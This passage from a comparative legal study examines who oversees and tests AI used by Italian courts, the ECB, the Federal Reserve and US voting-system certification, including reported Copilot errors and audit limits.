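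By July 2026 the CSM was still asking for the sandbox. It repeated that it "may" use an expert group, and added that it might have to change its internal rules first. The group therefore does not appear to have existed then, and no test by it is known. The council could set up the group without the ministry's consent, but the experts would need the ministry's cooperation to examine the tool's settings and records. They would also need staff. Dal Canto and Rovelli consider an in-house IT office essential to the group's work, and point out that the recommendations dropped the one the CSM had called for in 2024.

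The AI law also provides for sandboxes, but gives the CSM no role in them. Under Article 20, AgID and ACN run them jointly and consult the justice ministry about systems for judicial use. Iannone's later article, *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato*, recommended clarifying how the two schemes fit together, so that courts do not end up with competing places to test AI.

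### The Copilot trial

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a general assistant that can summarise, compare and draft documents. A version came by default with the Office software that the ministry supplies to judges. On 1 January 2026 the ministry's department for technological innovation began a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in judicial offices. The ministry therefore chose the tool, although the CSM had suggested in October 2025 that judges be allowed to try the advanced version if they wanted it. Paragraph 3 requires the ministry to consult AgID and ACN, but the CSM's account of the trial mentions no consultation of either.

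Members of a joint committee of the ministry and the CSM asked for guarantees about Copilot at a meeting on 20 January, and the ministry gave formal assurances on 12 February. It said that data stay in Italy, that its part of the service is separate from those of other customers, and that Microsoft does not train its models on judges' questions or files. The ministry can also label sensitive documents so that Copilot cannot process them, and it can switch off web searches. The CSM wrote that it could only take note of these guarantees. They cover confidentiality but not accuracy, and they are based on statements by Microsoft and the ministry.

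Evidence about Copilot's accuracy came from the people using it. On 29 April 2026 the CSM's technical unit reported on experience in several offices, mainly the civil court in Catania and the general prosecutor's office in Perugia. In one task, Copilot was told to catalogue lists of real estate using only the scanned documents provided, but it inserted a municipality that does not exist and did not mark the entry as uncertain. The unit also found invented hyperlinks and a tendency to fill gaps in the information with unsupported conclusions. The findings do not show how often Copilot makes such mistakes. In May the head of the ministry's department acknowledged that using Copilot without support carried risks, and announced a help desk and a "multi-model" approach.

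In July the CSM nevertheless allowed judges to use Copilot on case documents, including files containing personal data. It recommends removing names beforehand but does not require it. Material under investigative secrecy appears to remain excluded, because the update leaves in force whatever it does not expressly change. Judges must have had training, must work only within the ministry's system and must check every output before using it. In structured workflows like the one in Catania, the software must stop until a person approves the result.

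Copilot may sort and summarise case documents, set out each party's arguments, and compare their positions to identify what the court must decide and what the parties must prove. It may also help fill in standard forms, such as European arrest warrants. Judges may not use it to formulate the operative part of a ruling or delegate the writing of a judgment to it.

The CSM regards the new uses as analysing and reconstructing the case, not as legal assessment. The two are hard to separate, because identifying the disputed points often means deciding which facts matter in law. Iannone accepts the distinction but notes that organising the file can influence how a judge first sees the case. Identifying disputed points is likely to count as a high-risk use under the European Commission's draft guidelines. If the ministry supplies Copilot for that purpose after the high-risk duties start to apply,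 it may become the provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act and have to assess the system itself.

In the same document, the CSM concluded that Copilot in its standard configuration was not an adequate long-term solution for the courts, which need a system designed for legal work. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the wider permission. The council justified opening the tool to case files mainly by the new confidentiality guarantees, but keeping a file safely in Italy does not make its summary accurate, and accuracy still depends on the judge who checks it.

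The ministry could withdraw Copilot by ending the authorisation. The CSM could advise judges to stop using it, but its recommendations lack the force of law. An individual judge can only decline to use it. If the CSM discovered a serious fault, it would therefore have to persuade the ministry to remove the tool.

The ministry's guarantees keep judges' questions away from other customers and out of Microsoft's training data, but they do not restrict the ministry's own administrators, a gap that would be familiar to the Hesse judges. The CSM rules out using court archives to profile judges, and Iannone calls for strict limits on who may consult the usage records, for what purpose and for how long. As in Hesse, judges chosen by their colleagues could help check compliance, for example by inspecting Copilot's access logs.

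### Two government agencies and a warning from Brussels

Under Article 20 of the Italian law, AgID approves and monitors conformity assessment bodies, and ACN is the market surveillance authority. The article leaves financial institutions to their existing supervisors but makes no exception for courts, so ACN would supervise judges' AI as well as advise the ministry on whether to authorise it.

Dal Canto and Rovelli argue that neither agency has the independence required by Article 70 of the EU AI Act, because the government appoints their leaders and the prime minister directs and oversees both agencies. They add that the agencies cannot give judges the protection from interference that Article 74 demands. The Article 70 argument is open to dispute, because a government agency might meet that article's general requirement of independence. Article 74(8) is much harder for Italy to satisfy,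 because an agency under the prime minister's direction is neither a data protection authority nor as free from instructions as one, whereas Germany created a chamber that no minister may instruct.

The law expressly gives market surveillance to ACN, and it would be hard to read another authority into that provision. Italy could argue that Article 20 leaves the powers of its data protection authority intact and that Article 1 requires courts to interpret the whole law in line with the EU AI Act, but neither article changes the express grant to ACN. The conflict exists even before the high-risk duties start, because the market surveillance rules already apply.

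The European Commission had raised the problem before the law passed. According to the digital rights group Hermes Center (2025), the Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion on the bill in November 2024, reminding the government of the independence required by the police data protection directive. Agrati (2025) reports that the Commission also warned of possible infringement proceedings if Italy ignored its comments. Parliament kept both agencies, as did the government's later draft decree on their powers. No infringement case over the choice is known.

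No court ruling on Article 15 is known. The closest judgment concerns a related ministry project, a public database of court decisions. On 17 April 2025 the regional administrative court for Lazio held that automatically removing all personal data from the decisions was unlawful where it made them hard to understand. According to Iannone, the court objected to a uniform rule that left no room for weighing privacy against publicity. The case did not involve AI or the CSM's powers, but it shows that courts will review how the ministry handles judicial information.

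For Article 15 itself, Dal Canto and Rovelli suggest considering a joint body created by statute, like Spain's committee on electronic justice, which the justice ministry and the judicial council take turns chairing. As a last resort, they suggest that the CSM could ask the Constitutional Court to rule that the ministry had invaded the CSM's powers. The CSM would need a concrete act to challenge, such as an authorisation that changed how judges work. It recognised the ministry's exclusive power in July 2026, which would make the case harder to argue.

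A litigant could also raise the issue, for example by asking a court to refer the choice of ACN to the Court of Justice. But they would first have to know that the judge had used Copilot, and neither of the CSM's documents requires judges to disclose this.

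## Central banks: the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, and the US Federal Reserve choose their own software, whereas Italy has a dispute over who chooses software for judges. The question for the two banks is which outsiders may examine a model that rate-setters use, and how far that examination may extend into the rate decision. EU law lets several outside bodies examine the ECB, but none of them may review its monetary policy. The White House writes AI rules for the Federal Reserve, which then checks its own compliance.

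### The ECB's AI supervisor

Article 74(9) of the EU AI Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions. In the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the only exception is for the Court of Justice acting in its judicial capacity. The rule therefore covers the European Central Bank (ECB), although Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB to take instructions from EU institutions or national governments.

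The European Parliament and the Council jointly appoint the Supervisor for five years from a shortlist that the European Commission draws up. National governments, which sit in the Council, therefore share with Parliament the choice of who supervises the ECB's software. The Supervisor may not take instructions and can be dismissed only by the Court of Justice. In early 2025 Parliament and the Council preferred different candidates, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, whose term had ended the previous December, stayed in office. The office has been willing to confront the Commission, even though the Commission draws up the shortlist. In March 2024 it found that the Commission had broken data protection rules in its use of Microsoft 365, and the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers that investigation prominently.

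The AI Act gives the EDPS little to do in monetary policy, because the Act's high-risk list does not include inflation forecasts. The EDPS's clearest task at the ECB concerns recruitment software. Heimdall, a program the ECB uses to read questionnaires about candidates for the boards of commercial banks, is harder to classify because it processes information about people who want a job, but the ECB is not the employer.

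According to Recital 156 of the Act, an authority may also act against systems outside the high-risk list if they present a risk. But the Act ties "risk" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bad inflation forecast can cost borrowers a great deal without endangering any of those. Under the same recital, surveillance should not affect a supervised body's ability to work independently where EU law requires its independence. This is weaker than the guarantee for judges, which is in the binding text of Article 74(8). The difference probably matters little, because the treaty ranks above the AI Act. The EDPS would breach Article 130 of the treaty if it told the ECB which model to use for a rate decision, regardless of the recital.

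Under Article 100, the EDPS can also fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for other breaches, but the fines must not impair an institution's operation. Fines of that size could embarrass the ECB but are very unlikely to affect its interest-rate decisions.

The Digital Omnibus posed a more serious risk because it widened the powers of the Commission's AI Office. In a joint opinion on the proposal, the EDPB (the board of Europe's data protection authorities) and the EDPS welcomed a recital that excluded systems used by EU institutions from the AI Office's powers. They asked the legislators to move it into the binding text to ensure legal certainty and independent supervision. Their concern was reasonable, since the ECB may not take instructions from the Commission.

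### One office that certifies and polices

Under Article 43(1), the EDPS is also the notified body for certain biometric systems that EU institutions plan to use, including those that identify people at a distance. Suppose a company offers the ECB cameras that recognise known intruders in the entrance hall of its headquarters. The company may assess the cameras itself only if it has applied common technical standards or specifications, most of which do not exist yet. Otherwise, once the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, the EDPS will have to assess the cameras before use, and it will also supervise them afterwards.

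If the cameras then mistake visitors for intruders, the EDPS must decide whether to order a correction that would show its own certificate was wrong. If a private notified body had issued the certificate, a separate authority would make that decision. The EDPS's plan *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (March 2026) acknowledges the difficulty and promises internal safeguards and, "when required", a functional separation between the two roles. Separate teams would help, but the same Supervisor would head both. A standing agreement for a national authority to review disputed certificates would be a stronger safeguard, and it would not expose any monetary secrets, because the cameras play no part in setting interest rates.

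The EDPS is also the EU institutions' data protection authority and must itself comply with the AI Act, as it told a working group of the European Parliament in March (EDPS, 2026). Article 74(9) names no other authority for EU bodies, so the EDPS supervises its own AI, much as the Dutch Procurator-General would.

So far the EDPS has mostly prepared for this work. It set up an AI unit in October 2024 and a network of contacts in the institutions. In 2025 it began a pilot sandbox and asked the institutions which potentially high-risk systems they had. They reported more than a hundred AI systems in use or under development, and the high-risk ones were concentrated in security, justice and recruitment. Participation was voluntary, so the real number may be higher. Under the March plan, the EDPS plans to settle its procedures for complaints, fines and audits in 2026 and 2027. The plan lists staff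 and money as a challenge in supervising about 80 institutions. No EDPS test of an ECB system is known.

### Why independence does not keep investigators out

The ECB has resisted an outside investigator before. In 1999 the EU created OLAF, an anti-fraud office within the European Commission, with power to investigate every EU institution. The ECB decided that only its own internal auditors would carry out such investigations at the bank. It argued that an investigator attached to the Commission threatened its independence, and that the ECB's money did not come from the EU budget. In *Commission v ECB* (case C-11/00), the Court of Justice annulled the bank's decision on 10 July 2003.

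The Court held that the ECB's independence exists to shield it from political pressure while it carries out its tasks. Independence does not exempt the bank from the rest of EU law, and the treaty already subjected it to judicial review and to the EU's Court of Auditors. OLAF was administratively part of the Commission, but its director took no instructions from the Commission and could open an investigation only on a sufficiently serious suspicion. The ECB had not shown how such an investigation would hinder its work.

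This reasoning supports outside testing of the ECB's AI, provided that the tester is free from political instructions and keeps out of monetary policy. But OLAF needs a suspicion before it acts, while a software test is most useful before anyone suspects a fault. Routine testing therefore lets an outsider look inside the bank more often, though a test that uses published statistics intrudes far less than a search of an official's files.

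The judgment seems less strict than *Commission v Germany*, in which the risk of political influence was enough for a breach. The two are compatible because the German case concerned the supervisor's independence, whereas here the ECB was the body under investigation. Together, they suggest that the ECB must accept an examiner but can insist on an independent one.

### Auditors with a limited brief

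Article 27 of the ECB's Statute, a protocol to the EU treaties, already gives two kinds of auditor access to the bank. Independent external auditors examine the accounts, with full power to inspect the books and obtain information about the bank's transactions. The ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates, recommends these auditors, and the Council of the EU approves them. The European Court of Auditors, which itself uses AI, may examine only the operational efficiency of the ECB's management.

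The external auditors would have reason to look at a forecasting model only if it affected the accounts. The Court of Auditors could ask whether the ECB paid too much for the model and whether staff tested each new version before using it, but not whether the Governing Council was right to raise rates after reading the forecast.

In a 2016 report on the ECB's supervision of commercial banks, the European Court of Auditors complained that the ECB had not given it all the documents it needed. The ECB interpreted the auditors' mandate more narrowly than they did. In 2019 the two institutions signed an agreement on access to information about banking supervision. An AI tester with an equally vague mandate could expect the same dispute over model documentation and usage logs, so it would be better to list in advance the records the tester may see.

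### What Congress's auditor may not examine

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington has seven members, whom the President appoints to fourteen-year terms with the Senate's consent. The Board supervises twelve regional Reserve Banks, which are owned by commercial banks. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, consists of the governors and five Reserve Bank presidents.

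The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. It may audit the Federal Reserve too, but 31 U.S.C. 714(b), which goes back to a law of 1978, puts four subjects off limits:

- transactions for or with foreign central banks, foreign governments and non-private international financing organisations
- deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy
- transactions made under the direction of the Federal Open Market Committee
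- discussions and communications on these subjects among Board members and the Federal Reserve's officers and employees

The GAO could probably examine how the Board bought a forecasting model, whether the model is secure and who can change its code, because the model is not itself a deliberation. Its usage logs are harder to examine. Suppose a governor asks the model what inflation would do if rates rose by half a percentage point. The second exclusion very probably covers the logged exchange, because the question forms part of the governor's deliberations. The fourth exclusion may not, because it refers to communications among people and the model is neither an officer nor an employee. Congress wrote the statute before anyone could deliberate with software, and a short amendment could clarify whether the exclusions cover such exchanges.

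### Do the White House's AI rules bind the Federal Reserve?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. In April 2025 its director issued the current rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as memorandum M-25-21 to all executive departments and agencies, "including independent regulatory agencies". The memorandum uses the definition of that term in 44 U.S.C. 3502(5), which lists the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System first.

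The White House memorandum's AI rules therefore apply to the Federal Reserve Board. They do not apply to the GAO, which is Congress's auditor, or to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, because the statute excludes both from its definition of an agency.

The Federal Reserve Board accepts that OMB Memorandum M-25-21 applies to it. Its *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum* (2026), a web page updated on 30 October, states that M-25-21 "directs the Board to submit" a compliance plan every two years. The Board had also filed a plan, *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, under the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced.

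The 2026 page has an odd title because President Trump ordered executive agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The Board had changed its page by the end of October. The Court of Justice worried about this kind of accommodation when it wrote of "prior compliance", although the wording has no effect on interest rates and the Board may have decided that it was not worth disputing.

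It is less clear whether OMB could force an unwilling Board to comply. The duty to file a plan comes from a statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, but many of the detailed rules are in the memorandum. OMB normally has leverage over agencies through their budgets, but the Federal Reserve sets its own. No known court ruling addresses the question.

An executive order of February 2025 extended presidential control over independent agencies but expressly exempted the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy. The scope section of memorandum M-25-21 contains no such exemption. It does exclude basic and applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for the agency's use. A Board economist can therefore experiment with an AI forecasting model outside the rules, which apply once the purpose is to develop the model for the Board's own use.

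A later memorandum, M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, covers the output of language models. According to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a software vendor's guide, agencies that buy such models must require by contract that the models follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Board's October 2026 page refers only to M-25-21, so it is uncertain whether the Board applies the later memorandum. If it does, the White House has some influence over the standard for a program that summarises economic news for rate-setters. A president may have strong views on the economic questions involved, such as whether tariffs are raising prices.

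### How the Board checks itself

OMB Memorandum M-25-21 leaves the testing to each agency. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, last updated on 1 October 2025, describes how the Board does it. Staff who use AI in Board work report each use to an internal team, which looks for "high-impact" uses. Broadly, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to important services.

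A high-impact use of AI needs the explicit approval of the Board's Chief AI Officer and an assessment of its data, purpose, possible harms and testing. The officer can waive the minimum safeguards in limited circumstances, but must document the reasons, review the waiver every year and report both the waiver and the reasons to OMB. The White House influences this process mainly through the criteria, and does not run the tests or approve the systems itself.

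An inflation model probably would not count as high-impact, because rate-setters consider its forecast alongside other models, surveys and their own staff's judgement. The strictest safeguards would then not apply, even though the model could affect mortgage rates across the country. This limits OMB's influence over rate-setting, but it leaves the Board to decide how thoroughly to test the model.

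OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list their AI uses each year, and the public version of the Board's list tells outsiders something about how it uses AI. The Board's own team reviews which uses the guidance allows it to leave out of that version. The list covers the Board's work and the tasks it delegates to the Reserve Banks, so it would seem to omit a model that a Reserve Bank builds to advise its own president, even in a year when that president votes on interest rates.

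The Board's Inspector General provides a more independent check, although the Board's own leadership appoints the Inspector General. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (April 2025) lists the use of AI among the Board's main challenges, along with information security and IT modernisation. It warns about risks but does not test any model, and there is no known published audit of an AI forecasting model by the office.

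Federal law also limits the Inspector General's access. The chair of the Board can stop an audit that requires access to policy deliberations, or to documents behind policy decisions, if disclosure could significantly influence the economy or the markets. Documents about an inflation model could well meet that test. The chair must give the Inspector General written reasons for stopping an audit, and these go to Congress.

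### Two rulings on the same day

The Federal Reserve Board can resist an intrusive test of its AI only if its governors can refuse the White House without losing their jobs. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about whether a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) arose after President Trump dismissed two commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He dismissed them because they did not fit his priorities, although a statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and the Court found that the President must be able to remove officials who exercise such executive power. It overruled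 what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies, but did not decide whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve.

In August 2025 the President tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged false statements in mortgage documents that predated her time on the Board. The law allows him to remove a governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It ruled on the narrow ground that the President had given her neither proper notice of the evidence nor a chance to answer it.

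The majority also found the governors' protection from removal without cause constitutional, because the Federal Reserve continues a tradition of independent central banking that began before the Constitution with the Bank of North America and continued with the First Bank of the United States in 1791. It held that courts may review whether there is cause for removal, and that the threshold is substantial. The majority wrote that the appearance of independence matters as well as the fact, because suspicion of political control could defeat the Federal Reserve's purpose.

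The Federal Reserve therefore keeps its independence, but as an exception and by a single vote. The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook would be sufficient cause to remove her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* notes that the Court declined to define "cause" fully at this early stage of the case. The President could give Cook notice, hear her reply and try again to remove her.

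*Cook* protects governors from dismissal but does not settle which White House rules they must follow. A president might cite a breach of an AI memorandum as cause for removing a governor. A court would then ask how serious the breach was and how closely it related to the governor's duties. The majority feared that, without such limits, any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext. A critical report on a forecasting model could also be used this way. The head of the federal housing finance agency accused Cook on the basis of mortgage documents his agency had obtained. An executive agency that tested the Federal Reserve's models could hold much more sensitive records about the governors.

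*Slaughter* also narrows the choice of testers. Congress can no longer protect the leaders of an AI regulator with powers like the FTC's from being dismissed at will by the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes similar protections at other agencies as being on precarious legal footing. A body that only tests and reports might not exercise executive power, but the Court left that question open. The safer choices for the Federal Reserve are its own Inspector General, the GAO within the limits of its authority, and private or university laboratories.

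### Testing a model that forecasts inflation

Suppose each bank has an AI model that forecasts inflation a year ahead, and staff give its forecast to the rate-setters a week before they meet. An outsider could start by comparing the model's past forecasts with actual inflation. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Model's forecast (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Previous year's inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
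| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The forecasts were too low by 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points. The average error is 0.5 points, so the model has a downward bias. To measure the typical size of an error, forecasters often square the errors, average the squares and take the square root, which gives about 0.55 points here. A simple rule that next year's inflation will equal this year's would score about 0.39, so the rule is more accurate than the AI here. A real test would need far more than four years of forecasts, but the method would be the same.

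The tester must make sure that the model has no information from after the forecast date. Statistical offices revise their figures, so each test forecast should use only the data available on its date. This is harder to ensure with language models. In December 2021 the ECB projected that inflation in 2022 would be 3.2 per cent, but it was 8.4 per cent. A language model trained in 2025 may get 2022 right simply because its training text described the price surge. For a fair test, the tester must either use a model whose training data stop before the forecast date or have the model forecast future inflation and wait for the figures.

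An outsider could run several other tests without learning what any rate-setter thinks. They could check that the same inputs give nearly the same forecast each time, and that the forecast stays usable when one data series arrives late. A red team could plant false reports of food shortages in the news feed to see how far the forecast moves, much as hired hackers attack financial firms under the ECB's TIBER-EU framework. The outsider could also check who can change the model's settings and whether the bank records each change.

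Testing comes closer to policy when the tester decides which errors are worse. Suppose a tester scores inflation forecasts by adding up the sizes of their errors, but counts a forecast that is too low twice as heavily as one that is too high. The best forecast under this score is the figure that inflation has a two-thirds chance of staying below, which is higher than the median. A developer who tuned the model to the test would make it forecast higher inflation, which would strengthen the case for higher interest rates. How much to fear high inflation compared with low inflation is a central question of monetary policy, and a tester who sets the weights answers part of it. It would be better to report the two kinds of error separately and let the bank weigh them.

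A central bank's forecasts are also hard to test because the bank acts on them. If the model predicts inflation of 4 per cent, the bank raises interest rates, and inflation comes in at 2.5 per cent, the forecast may have been poor or the policy may have worked. To tell which, the tester would have to estimate what inflation would have been without the increase, which amounts to assessing the bank's decision. Forecasts for the next few months largely avoid the problem, since interest rates usually take much longer to affect prices.

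The tester could also examine what the staff do with the model's output. The tester could reasonably count how often they adjusted the forecast and check whether the adjustments made it more accurate, as long as the figures are old. Someone who sees the current forecast before the meeting has information that bond traders would pay for. The Federal Reserve already releases its staff forecasts after about five years, so researchers can make similar comparisons without special access. But asking a governor why she disregarded the model before last month's vote would be an inquiry into deliberations, which section 714(b) bars the GAO from auditing and Article 130 is meant to protect at the ECB.

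No outside body has a clear duty to carry out these tests at either bank. Either bank could commission them, much as the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report of April 2024 found that some of the software was out of date and that the main economic model had significant shortcomings. He made twelve recommendations about how the Bank forecasts and explains its decisions, but left the decisions to its rate-setters.

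The Board's compliance plan already provides for sharing information with other central banks to support peer review of AI models and code. Foreign central bankers understand the subject and do not answer to the US government. But they may be lenient with colleagues whose help they will want in the next financial crisis, and the Board does not have to publish what they find.

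## United States voting systems: certification by a bipartisan commission

Private laboratories have tested most American voting machines for almost twenty years, under a federal scheme that certifies voting equipment such as ballot scanners and vote-counting software. The scheme does not certify AI, but it is the closest American precedent for certifying AI in elections, because it has to keep the government of the day away from machines whose results could remove it from office. The executive has put the scheme under heavy pressure since 2025.

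### How the Help America Vote Act divides the work

Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002, after disputed punch-card ballots in Florida left the 2000 presidential election undecided for five weeks. The Act created the Election Assistance Commission, which distributes federal money and certifies voting equipment. States and counties run the elections, and in many states the chief election official is an elected party politician. A federal certificate therefore also reassures voters who distrust their state's choice of machine.

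The commission has four seats, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans. The president appoints the members with the Senate's consent, after party leaders in Congress recommend candidates. The commission can act only if three members approve, so neither party can decide anything alone.

A voting system reaches the voters in six steps:

1. A technical committee drafts the federal guidelines. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chairs it. Two advisory boards and the public comment on the draft, and the commissioners vote on it.
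2. NIST evaluates laboratories that want to test voting equipment and recommends the competent ones to the commission.
3. The commissioners vote on accrediting each laboratory. If they accredit one that NIST did not recommend, they must publish an explanation.
4. The maker of a voting system chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it to test the system against the guidelines.
5. The commission's staff review the laboratory's report, and the agency issues or refuses the certificate.
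6. Each state decides whether its counties may buy equipment without a certificate.

The executive leads the drafting of the guidelines and screens the laboratories through NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The president also chooses the commissioners, and so indirectly influences every vote they take. The Act gives the executive no part in the tests, the decision on a certificate or what the states do with it.

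States take part in federal certification voluntarily, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* page. Stella (2026), in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it*, reports that most states nevertheless require certification before buying a machine. The maker of an uncertified system therefore loses most of the market. VotingWorks, a non-profit maker, could sell in only a few states before it obtained its certificate and can now sell in nearly all of them.

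The process is slow. The commissioners adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines in February 2021, and the commission certified the first system under it, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, on 7 July 2025. By mid-October 2026 the list for version 2.0 had four entries, including a second version of the same Hart system. VotingWorks (2026) announced its certificate on 28 September, after a process that took nearly two years, according to Stella. The commission sets no price for testing. Makers have estimated that testing a new system costs from several hundred thousand dollars to more than a million.

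At that pace, an AI product would be several models out of date before its first version passed. The process delays security updates even for ordinary software, because a certificate covers one exact version. Before installing an update, the maker must show the commission that the change is harmless or pay for more tests.

### When the maker pays the laboratory

Two companies, Pro V&V in Alabama and SLI Compliance in Colorado, have done nearly all the testing in recent years, and both depend on a few voting-system manufacturers for business. A laboratory that finds many faults delays its client's sales, and the client can take its next product elsewhere. This creates a risk that the laboratories will test too leniently.

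Some early evidence supports the concern that laboratories tested voting systems too leniently. In 2007 California's secretary of state hired University of California researchers to examine systems from three makers, all of which had passed federal tests. The researchers found ways to defeat the security of all three. They had access to source code and looked for attacks, whereas the laboratories mostly checked the machines against a list of requirements. The machines may therefore have passed as much because the list was weak as because the laboratories were lenient.

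The makers' defenders reply that a laboratory has more to lose from a bad reputation than from one unhappy client, because it cannot work without accreditation. In 2006 the commission withheld accreditation from Ciber, then the largest tester of voting software, after inspectors found that the company could not document that it had run all the required tests. In 2008 the commission suspended SysTest Labs (later SLI Compliance), partly for undocumented test methods and unqualified staff, and reinstated it some months later.

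The commission also approves the test plan in advance and publishes the plan and the final report. Ben Adida, who runs VotingWorks, told Stella that the commission's staff are "very hands-on" throughout the testing. Adida benefits if people respect the certificate, but his description fits the procedure. VotingWorks releases its source code, so an outside engineer can repeat part of the laboratory's work, but for most other makers' systems the engineer can read the report and not the code.

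These restraints answer much of the objection, but they depend on a working commission. Under the Act, only a vote of the commissioners can revoke a laboratory's accreditation. There have been no commissioners since July 2026, so revocation, the strongest sanction, is unavailable.

Changing how laboratories are paid and chosen would help more than imposing stricter rules on them. A bill that Representative Rush Holt introduced in 2007 would have had makers pay for testing through an account held by the commission, which would have assigned laboratories at random. No laboratory could then have won business by being lenient, but Congress did not pass the bill. With two laboratories, a random draw offers little variety, though it would stop makers from choosing their own tester.

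### The order to rewrite the guidelines

On 25 March 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14248*, which covered citizenship papers, postal ballots and voting equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 4(b) directed the commission to amend version 2.0 of the guidelines so that voting systems provide a paper record that the voter can check, and do not count votes from a barcode or QR code, except where voters with disabilities need it. Within 180 days, the commission was also to review existing systems under the new standards and rescind every certificate based on earlier ones.

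The ban on barcodes addressed a real problem. A voter makes choices on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a sheet with a list of names and a code. The voter can read the names, but the scanner counts the code, so the voter could not tell if faulty or hacked software had printed a code that did not match the names. Computer scientists had raised concerns about these ballots long before the order. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, hundreds of counties in 19 states give them to all their voters, and Georgia, South Carolina and Delaware use them statewide.

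The deadline was much harder to defend. When Trump signed the order, no system was certified under version 2.0, so rescinding the older certificates would have left no certified systems. By the end of the 180 days, on 21 September 2025, the agency had certified one. For the congressional elections in November 2026, states that require a certificate would have had to buy that system, change their laws or count by hand. The deadline passed without a mass withdrawal of certificates.

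Several courts had meanwhile blocked other parts of the order. Judges in Massachusetts and the District of Columbia dealt mainly with proof of citizenship and deadlines for postal ballots. On 30 January 2026, for example, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly barred federal agencies from asking about citizenship when they hand out voter registration forms (Verdin, 2026, *Judge blocks additional citizenship provisions*). Neither line of cases settled who controls the equipment guidelines.

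Washington and Oregon, which vote by mail, did challenge section 4(b). On 9 January 2026 John Chun, a federal district judge in Seattle, ruled for them on most of their claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Strikes Citizenship Proof for Mail-In Voter Registration*, he found that the order's provisions on the national form, the guidelines and the certification process violated the separation of powers, and barred the commission from carrying them out. The Missoula Current reported that he also held that the president could not attach new conditions to money Congress had granted to the states. Without that limit, a president could have used the commission's grants to pressure states to adopt standards they were free to refuse.

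The reasoning fits the Act well. Congress specified who drafts the guidelines, who comments on them and how many commissioners must agree. The president appoints the commissioners but cannot vote or tell them what to decide. A president who thinks barcoded ballots are unsafe can say so during the public comment period, like anyone else.

The ruling protects more than the two states that sued. The Supreme Court had restricted injunctions that reach beyond the parties to a case in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), but Chun explained that Washington and Oregon could not get full relief unless the order bound the commission completely. This is clearly right for the guidelines, because there is one set for the whole country and the commission can't amend it for only some states.

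The White House said it expected to win eventually, and the Washington Examiner's *Judge rules Trump funding threat over voting forms is unconstitutional* reported that an appeal was likely. As of early December 2026, no higher court is known to have revived section 4(b).

### A commission without commissioners

On 9 July 2026, President Trump fired two of the three remaining commissioners and the third resigned, according to Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026). The fourth seat was already empty. Ten days earlier, *Trump v. Slaughter* had widened presidents' power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, but the commissioners had little protection even before that ruling, because the Act does not say when a president may dismiss them. The White House defended the removals, according to ABC News' *Trump forces out Election Assistance Commission's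 final members ahead of the midterms* (2026), and leading Democrats condemned them.

The staff have kept the scheme running. A document the agency issued in August allows them to continue certifying systems and paying out security grants, and they approved VotingWorks in September. Ben Hovland, one of the dismissed commissioners, told Stella that the commissioners had prepared procedures for a period without a quorum. The agency had some experience of such periods, because all four seats were vacant from December 2011 to January 2015 and the commission again had fewer than three members from March 2018 to February 2019.

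Without commissioners, the agency cannot make new policy, change its certification requirements or hold public hearings. Barbara Simons, a long-standing member of its board of advisors, described the guidelines as "frozen in time". The removals have also blocked the president's own plan, because even if an appeal court upheld section 4(b), nobody could lawfully adopt the ban on barcodes until at least three new commissioners took office.

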